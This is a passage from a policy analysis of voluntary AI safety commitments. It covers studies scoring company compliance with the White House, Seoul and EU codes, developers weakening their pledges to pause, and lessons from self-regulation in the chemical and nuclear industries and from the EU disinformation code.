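A company can also face legal trouble for a promise that no AI law covers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which generally involve a statement or omission that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice.

Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every new version of its chatbot, but releases three versions without such tests. The claim is specific and false, and a school or parent might have relied on it. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the developer had said only that it cared deeply about safety. Even when the claim is specific, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act under its general powers. It can order the company to stop, and then seek penalties if the company disobeys.

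Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading if the company told consumers that the code binds it, the broken promise was firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach is likely to change an average consumer's decision.

Both clauses above would probably fail this test. "Empowering trust and safety teams" is too vague to verify. The EU code's five-day deadline for getting a document to the AI Office is easy to verify, but few people would choose a chatbot because its developer met that deadline. Consumer law is therefore most useful for specific claims about matters that customers care about, such as privacy, child safety and whether a product has been tested. It is less useful for promises that mainly protect people who never use the product.

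These legal risks can also discourage clear promises. A lawyer who wants to protect a company from a deception claim has good reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to". The EU code partly counters that incentive by offering an easier way to show compliance in return for firm commitments.

### How much industry shaped the texts

Trade associations had a clear role in writing only one of the six texts, the Chinese one, which the AIIA organised under government guidance. Elsewhere, large developers mostly dealt with governments directly. CSIS judges that the Seoul text probably resulted from repeated negotiation with AI companies in the weeks before the summit, and describes the text as one of the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. Companies that signed kept control over their thresholds and much of their disclosure, but critics and lawmakers can hold them to the frameworks they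 publish.

The public record doesn't show who proposed particular clauses in the White House commitments. Their wording left companies plenty of freedom but also committed them to outside red-teaming and public reports, which cost money and can reveal embarrassing results. Governments wrote the actions in the G7 code, and companies later helped test the OECD's questionnaire. Neither text is good evidence of what trade associations, as opposed to individual companies, achieved.

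The drafting of the EU code was more open. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, and the Commission held separate workshops for model providers. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, recommended such programmes during the drafting and says the final text reflects many of its suggestions. Including them may well improve security, but it also creates demand for HackerOne's services.

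Before the code was finished, the chairs of the drafting groups dropped key performance indicators, which could have given officials set measures for judging each commitment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and said the final text was not expected to have any either. That draft had 16 commitments for the most advanced models, while the final safety chapter has ten. The lower number is weak evidence of a concession, because the drafters could have merged commitments without removing their content.

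Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, called the finished code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. She was trying to persuade companies to sign, so she had a reason to stress their influence. The code was a compromise. Developers kept the right to define acceptable risk, and smaller ones can get simpler procedures, but developers also accepted fixed deadlines and a regulator's access to their unredacted frameworks. Meta's complaint that the code went beyond the AI Act had some basis, because the code asks for independent outside evaluation in many cases and the Act doesn't require it.

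No trade association appears on the published lists of Paris Call signatories, though Canada's list includes four outside organisations, among them Bengio's safety group LawZero. The published versions show that the text changed late, but not who changed it. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification". The commitments that follow do not create a body to carry out verification.

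Companies may have influenced binding law more through their own practices than through the drafting of any one code. CSIS found that state bills became law when they were close to what developers already did, while the most demanding bills failed. Anthropic openly took this approach by publishing a model transparency framework for legislators to draw on. The framework proposed that the largest developers publish safety frameworks, but CSIS was surprised that it had no measures to protect model weights, which nearly all the other frameworks included. Lawmakers who start from a company's existing practice can write rules they know are workable, but they also need to look for what the company left out.

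## Do companies keep their commitments, and do the commitments change what they do?

A company can keep a commitment without changing what it does. In September 2023, Salesforce signed the White House commitments, which included a promise to protect children. When Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept the commitments, they credited Salesforce for its role in a task force against child sexual abuse material, citing a source from 2019. Salesforce can't have joined that task force because of a promise it made four years later.

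A company can also break a promise that did change its behaviour. Suppose a developer promises to have outsiders test ten models but has only seven tested. If it would have had two tested without the promise, the promise led to five more tests even though the developer broke it. A rival that was already having twelve models tested could make the same promise and keep it without doing anything new.

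Most of the available evidence concerns compliance, meaning whether companies did what they promised. Showing that a promise changed a company's conduct also requires knowing what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

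On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, 25 out of 30 (83%), and Apple the lowest, 4 out of 30 (13%). Apple did not sign until July 2024, so it had five months to act before the cut-off, while the others had at least fifteen. These figures come from the study's scores for each indicator, which differ slightly from some totals in its text.

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
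|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Nine companies got full marks because they make neither |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing with government |
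| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the White House list |
| Helping with society's greatest problems | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | No frontier developer met all three indicators |

The abstract gives a lower average for protecting model weights, 17%. The two averages differ because of Palantir, a data analysis company that Wang and colleagues did not consider a frontier developer. Palantir gets full marks by default in the detailed scores but counts as zero in the lower average. The other 15 companies average 18%, so the lower figure better describes how they did.

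The default marks also raise the overall average. If each company's score left out the indicators that didn't apply to it, the average would fall from 53% to about 49%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. But each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one developer, so companies can disclose something about their security without revealing everything.

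Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for steps towards a commitment even if they were also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

Some companies judged their own compliance more favorably than the researchers did. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

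### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Part of this gap exists because membership itself earned credit. Two indicators covered whether a company shared non-public safety information with other companies, and whether it belonged to a forum that did so. All six members earned credit on both, which added 6.7 percentage points to each of their scores. Non-members sometimes earned this credit in other ways, which added an average of 1.3 points to theirs. The two indicators therefore explain only about 5 points of the gap. Without them, members would average 73% and non-members 42%.

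The remaining 30 points could have several causes. The members include some of the world's largest companies, which can afford red teams, bug bounties and long technical reports. The forum also admits only companies that can already show a record of safety work, so its members probably had better practices before they joined. Members may also publish more about what they do, which would raise their scores even if their conduct were the same.

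Early signing is another possible explanation. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, well above those that signed later. But six of the seven are also forum members, so it is hard to separate early signing from membership as an explanation. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, about the same as many later signatories. Its score doesn't support the idea that signing early was enough for a high score, though one company is too little evidence to settle the question.

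Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024, almost a year after they signed the commitments. Scoring both companies just before they joined and again a year later would show whether their practices improved.

### How many companies published a safety framework?

The central promise of the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, is easier to check.

Ten of the 16 original signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy by March 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities of AI models. At most ten therefore met the deadline. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral,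 Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing.

Of the four companies that signed just before the deadline, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks by March, while MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter test. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the pledge. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The compliance rate was about 63% if any published framework counts, but 38% if the framework must contain everything the companies promised.

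Most of the companies that missed the deadline still had no framework in November 2025, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Being publicly listed as lacking a framework was evidently not enough to make these two companies publish one.

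### What the frameworks promise

A company can satisfy the most visible part of the Seoul pledge by publishing a framework that promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%.

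These figures measure what companies wrote down, not how much of it they carried out. The standard was also deliberately demanding, since it came from industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. A fairer benchmark may be the best provision that any of the 12 companies had already adopted on each criterion. A framework combining those provisions would score 54%, three times the median.

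The gap is widest for governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The best provisions combined would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which banks and nuclear operators have used for years, so AI companies could adopt it too. The gap is narrower for risk analysis, where the best provisions combined would score only 39% and good methods may not exist yet.

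SaferAI, the non-profit where the study's researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and gives the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the connection affected the result.

Vague wording lowers a framework's score and makes a later breach hard to prove. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development keeps its word whether or not it pauses. All 12 companies also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

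### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A and 2.0 to a C.

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework? | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score |
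|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu AI | No | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

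Four companies got lower grades than in the previous edition, and only Meta got a higher one. Some of the change may come from the index's addition of a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

The index also partly measures how willing companies are to make promises and answer questions. It gives credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and for completing the institute's own survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it had to assume official company reports were truthful. The grades are therefore better evidence of visible safety practice than of whether a company kept a particular promise.

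Some of the evidence behind the grades is more informative. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that external testing of a model was completed only after staff had been using it widely internally for some time. Testing this late can be consistent with a promise to test before public release, but the kind of risk that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed a few weeks later goes unchecked.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

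The most prominent promise that a company has changed was Anthropic's. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026.

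Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was that its competitors had not made the same commitment. It warned in its new policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reported that the company also said government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

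This is an example of the free-riding problem, and Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but the company also had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause demands little of a company until one of its models gets close to the threshold, so companies have the strongest reason to abandon the promise just when it would start to matter.

The old policy already had an exception, so the change was smaller than it first appears. The May 2025 version said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk.

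Anthropic also took on new duties in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports. These measures could give outsiders more evidence about the company's decisions, but they don't oblige it to stop. The Future of Life Institute's panel still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine companies, but one panel member wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

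Whether the change broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, as the commitments require, and Stelling and colleagues contrasted this openness with other companies' unexplained changes. But the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds has no exception for what competitors do.

### Weaker promises at other companies

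Like Anthropic, the companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported the index's findings. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

Smaller changes in wording can matter as much. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks:

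| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | Outside red teams will test safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI, emergencies | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | Threshold is "substantially accelerating" progress, with no number |
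| Google DeepMind, safety case | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Names three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Neither company explained these changes clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes fixed problems with the commitments or weakened them. A company may have good reasons for such edits. It may have chosen its first thresholds badly, or its internal practice may be stricter than its public text.

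Google DeepMind's later version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If several companies do this, one company's decision to lower its safeguards gives the others a reason to lower theirs. But the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Both concerns are valid and suggest that a strict limit is more likely to last if all the main competitors accept it together.

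By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this support depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms others could verify. None of the three offered to pause first or said what should trigger a pause.

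Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. Giving up a contract is stronger evidence that a company takes a limit seriously than publishing the limit.

### Missing and late safety reports

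xAI appears to have broken a commitment, rather than openly revised it, when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. The company had said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities, limits and test results.

xAI also changed its thresholds after the release. Its draft framework from February 2025 had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those limits. xAI could argue that a draft isn't binding, or that the original limits were too low. Even so, the episode shows how a company can avoid the consequences of a threshold that it controls itself.

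Disputes over late reports are often harder to judge than this one, because a company can call a public launch a preview or say that an updated model isn't different enough to need its own report. The Seoul commitments set a date for frameworks but not for reports on individual models. A promise to publish test results by the day the public first gets access would leave much less room for dispute.

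### Did the promises cause the conduct?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first voluntary safety policies to September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Anthropic, at least, wrote its framework without the Seoul pledge. The pledge more likely influenced companies that published close to the deadline, such as xAI, which published a draft in February 2025. A company with no plans for a framework would have had little other reason to publish one that month.

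The White House scores are less useful for judging whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues searched for actions going back to the start of 2023, more than six months before any company signed, so a company could earn credit for something it had done before making a promise. Every company in the study had signed, so there are no non-signatories to compare them with.

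The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the commitments at Seoul and those that didn't. Five of the seven signatories it covers have published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories has. The signatories also have a higher average score, 1.45 against 0.67. But the commitments may not explain these differences, because companies that already took safety seriously were probably more willing to sign, and the index itself gives credit for signing.

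Nationality also complicates the comparison. Both companies that didn't sign, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and so are three of the signatories. None of these five had published a framework by late 2025, so signing made no visible difference to publication among them. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which didn't, have almost identical scores.

As new laws approached, several AI companies did more of what the laws would require while weakening voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU came closer. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, the month before California's SB 53 took effect. Over roughly the same period, four of these five companies weakened their promises to pause, which SB 53 does not require.

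This pattern suggests that laws have a stronger effect than voluntary promises, but it isn't conclusive, because models also became much more capable in the same period. That gave companies more to write about in their frameworks and more to lose from a pause. The laws may even have led companies to adopt some of the vaguer wording, since SB 53 makes firm promises legally riskier.

A company can also restrain itself without a promise to pause. In April 2026, two months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected users because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. It may have been worried about the harm, its reputation or its legal liability. Researchers would miss this decision if they counted only promises, and might wrongly credit it to the old pledge if they looked only at how companies restrained themselves.

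The evidence that the commitments change what companies do is strongest for the publication of safety frameworks. The Seoul deadline probably led some companies to release frameworks that they would otherwise have released later or not at all. There is much less evidence that the pledges made companies delay a dangerous model or spend more on security, because those decisions are mostly private and have many other possible causes.

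### A study that could settle the question

A better study would track the same practices before and after signing, both in companies that signed and in similar companies that didn't. Suppose the share of signatories using outside testers rose from 40% to 70%, while the share of other companies doing so rose from 30% to 50%. The estimated effect of signing would be 10 percentage points, which is the 30-point rise among signatories minus the 20-point rise among the other companies.

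This method, known as difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have improved at the same rate without the promise. Researchers could test that assumption by checking whether the groups were improving at the same rate for a year or two before anyone signed. They could also track safety practices that the promise didn't mention. If those improved just as much, something other than the promise probably caused the improvement.

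Assigning companies at random would give more convincing evidence of whether commitments change what companies do. A government preparing a new set of commitments could recruit 20 willing companies and draw lots to decide which ten sign first and which ten a year later. Auditors would examine all 20 before the first group signed and again just before the second group did. They would need confidential access because signing may lead companies to publish more about their safety practices without improving them.

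With so few companies, the study could detect only a large effect. If seven companies in the first group and four in the second had adopted a practice by the end of the year, luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about 18% of the time. If the numbers were nine and three, the chance would be about 1%. Companies in the second group might also start preparing early, which would make the promise look less effective than it was.

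Governments could start with a simpler measure. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. A company isn't a reliable judge of what it would have done without the commitment. But if it had to report when each practice began, outsiders could at least identify those already in place when it signed.

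## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Economists have run something close to a controlled study of self-regulation in the US chemical industry, though nobody has yet run a controlled study of AI pledges. Federal law has required chemical plants to report their toxic releases since 1987, two years before the industry's main trade association adopted a safety code, so researchers can compare members with non-members over time. Self-regulation by US nuclear operators is harder to measure but appears to have worked much better. An EU code on disinformation is the closest match to AI industry codes in membership, since Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed it.

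### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

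The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no required level of performance. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

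*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. The 130 to 160 member firms were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

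Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation a year, and it stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had done harm.

After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Measured by facility instead of by firm, the increases were about 13 and 6 points. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused. King and Lenox suggest the programme might have helped indirectly by turning the attention of campaigners and neighbours towards companies that hadn't joined.

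Comparisons like this can mislead because the companies that join may be the ones that find pollution hard to reduce. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that affect a company's decision to join but should not affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but emissions at its Louisiana plant should stay the same. This assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learned in New Jersey in Louisiana.

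Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but neither this study nor an earlier draft of it found a worthwhile reduction. The draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with a margin of error from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

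Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

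One plausible reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Sharing good practice may be enough when a company already wants the result but does not know how to achieve it.

### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the process. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years. Accredited firms visited headquarters and plants to check whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not whether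 its emissions had reached any particular level.

In the published version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change, with non-members as the comparison group, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents.

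Auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Certification may also have had little left to add, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered about 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Checking management systems is not always useless, though. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which Responsible Care modelled its certification. The studies found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones.

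The programme benefited its members, even if it didn't benefit their neighbours. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that the federal workplace safety agency carried out fewer planned inspections at members' facilities, and possibly more lenient ones. The overall chance of an inspection was no lower, because complaints and accidents also trigger visits. But planned inspections are the ones that can catch a problem before anyone is hurt, and the agency was relying on membership, which was a weak indicator of pollution.

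### The nuclear industry's institute

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Supporters of self-regulation cite INPO more often than any other example, largely because of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO had transformed safety practices that had been appalling before the accident.

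INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators. The teams read the plant's procedures and watch it operate, then give it a numerical grade. The reports are confidential, but INPO shows the grades to the chief executives of all the operators when they meet. A chief executive whose plant has a low grade must therefore face peers who know about it and who would suffer from an accident there.

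Besides the embarrassment, a poor INPO rating affects a plant's insurance premium and coverage, and INPO can take its concerns to the company's board, according to a 2011 presentation published by CSIS. This pressure has sometimes led to executive changes or a plant shutdown. After some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and strengthened that authority.

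All 27 operators have remained members of INPO, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can close them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

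The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the value and the limits of the inspections. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The NRC did not close the plant until March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. By then, more than two years after INPO identified the decline, its private warnings had not corrected it.

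### How much credit does INPO deserve?

Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report that US nuclear plants produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. They treat this percentage as a measure of efficiency. It is also loosely related to safety, since a plant that keeps breaking down produces less, but an operator could raise output for a while by postponing maintenance. The United States had no major nuclear accident between Three Mile Island and the time they wrote.

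Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major factor in these improvements. They may be right, but the trend alone can't prove it. Output was already rising before INPO existed. The accident also led the NRC to tighten its rules, and operators gained decades of experience and had a strong financial reason to keep expensive plants running. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this as a reason Responsible Care is easier to study than programmes in more concentrated industries.

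The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence than it may appear. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a critical report from a watchdog group, quotes an NRC commissioner as saying in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50. If that estimate was right, the industry had about an even chance of reaching 2005 without a severe accident even if nothing improved.

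POGO also argues, in a paper whose title comes from an NRC official's 1987 complaint, that the NRC deferred too much to the industry. If that's right, INPO may have weakened the regulator that made its threats believable. This is hard to settle because INPO's reports are confidential, so the public can't compare its findings with the NRC's.

Even admirers of the institute have presented it as an addition to regulation. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, recommended that oil companies create a similar body, and NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog, welcomed the idea. But the commission insisted that self-policing could not replace government oversight. It had seen the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, act as both the oil industry's safety adviser and its lobbyist. The association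 had for years resisted a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system, preferring voluntary practices. The government finally announced the rule in September 2010, five months after the explosion.

### The EU code on disinformation

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising trade associations signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to close fake accounts, label political advertising and stop disinformation sites from earning advertising money. Before the launch, an advisory panel of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics objected that the code had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement.

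Facebook, Google and Twitter did send the European Commission monthly reports before the 2019 European elections, and annual self-assessments afterwards. But the Commission concluded in 2020 that companies applied the code inconsistently across services and countries, and that the code lacked common definitions and indicators for judging the results. For example, a platform might report how many fake accounts it had closed without showing how many were still active. The number of closures can rise because the platform is working harder or because there are more fake accounts to find.

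A much stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. It required the largest platforms to report every six months in a common format. When the first reports were published in February 2023, the Commission singled out Twitter's for having too little data. Twitter left the code that May, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company.

Twitter faced no penalty under the code for leaving, but it remained subject to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under that law. The violations included an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers seeking data, both of which the 2022 code also addressed.

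In July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under the Act. Signing is still voluntary, but the yearly independent audits that the Act requires now cover the commitments a platform has made. If a platform refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission can also count that against it when deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

Making the commitments more binding also gave companies a reason to sign fewer of them, since they could still choose which ones to sign. In January 2025, before the change took effect, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments.

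It remains unclear how much any version of the code reduced disinformation. Nobody collected comparable figures on the spread of disinformation before 2018, so there is no equivalent of the data on toxic releases. Reports did improve when the Commission specified their contents, but the voluntary code could not keep a large company from leaving when its new owner no longer wanted to take part.

### Surveillance and explicit threats

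The three cases suggest that promises need a regulator behind them, but regulators can apply pressure in different ways. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn which of those that promised to police themselves would comply better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. A possible explanation for both findings is that steady inspection makes compliance a normal part of the business, while a company that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away.

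Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. A voluntary programme may therefore do least for the companies that most need to change. These results concern air pollution, where inspectors knew what to look for and could rely on decades of law, so they may not fully apply to a new technology. But they suggest that a government should judge a promise partly by the circumstances in which a company made it.

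### Which conditions carry over to AI?

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and can find out what individual companies do. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure from campaigners or a possible law, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The table compares the three cases on these and related points.

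| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 130 to 160, with many rivals outside | Every US operator | 34 signatories in 2022, of very different kinds |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Weaker, because the public knows the main platforms by name |
| Measurable outcomes | Toxic releases and accidents | Output, shutdowns and accidents | Few comparable figures |
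| Inspection | Self-assessment, then audits of management systems | Peer teams inspect plants | Self-reporting, then audits from 2025 |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | Grades seen by other chief executives, insurance costs, pressure on boards | None in the original code |
| Government backstop | Separate pollution and safety laws | A regulator that can close a plant | The Digital Services Act, from 2023 |
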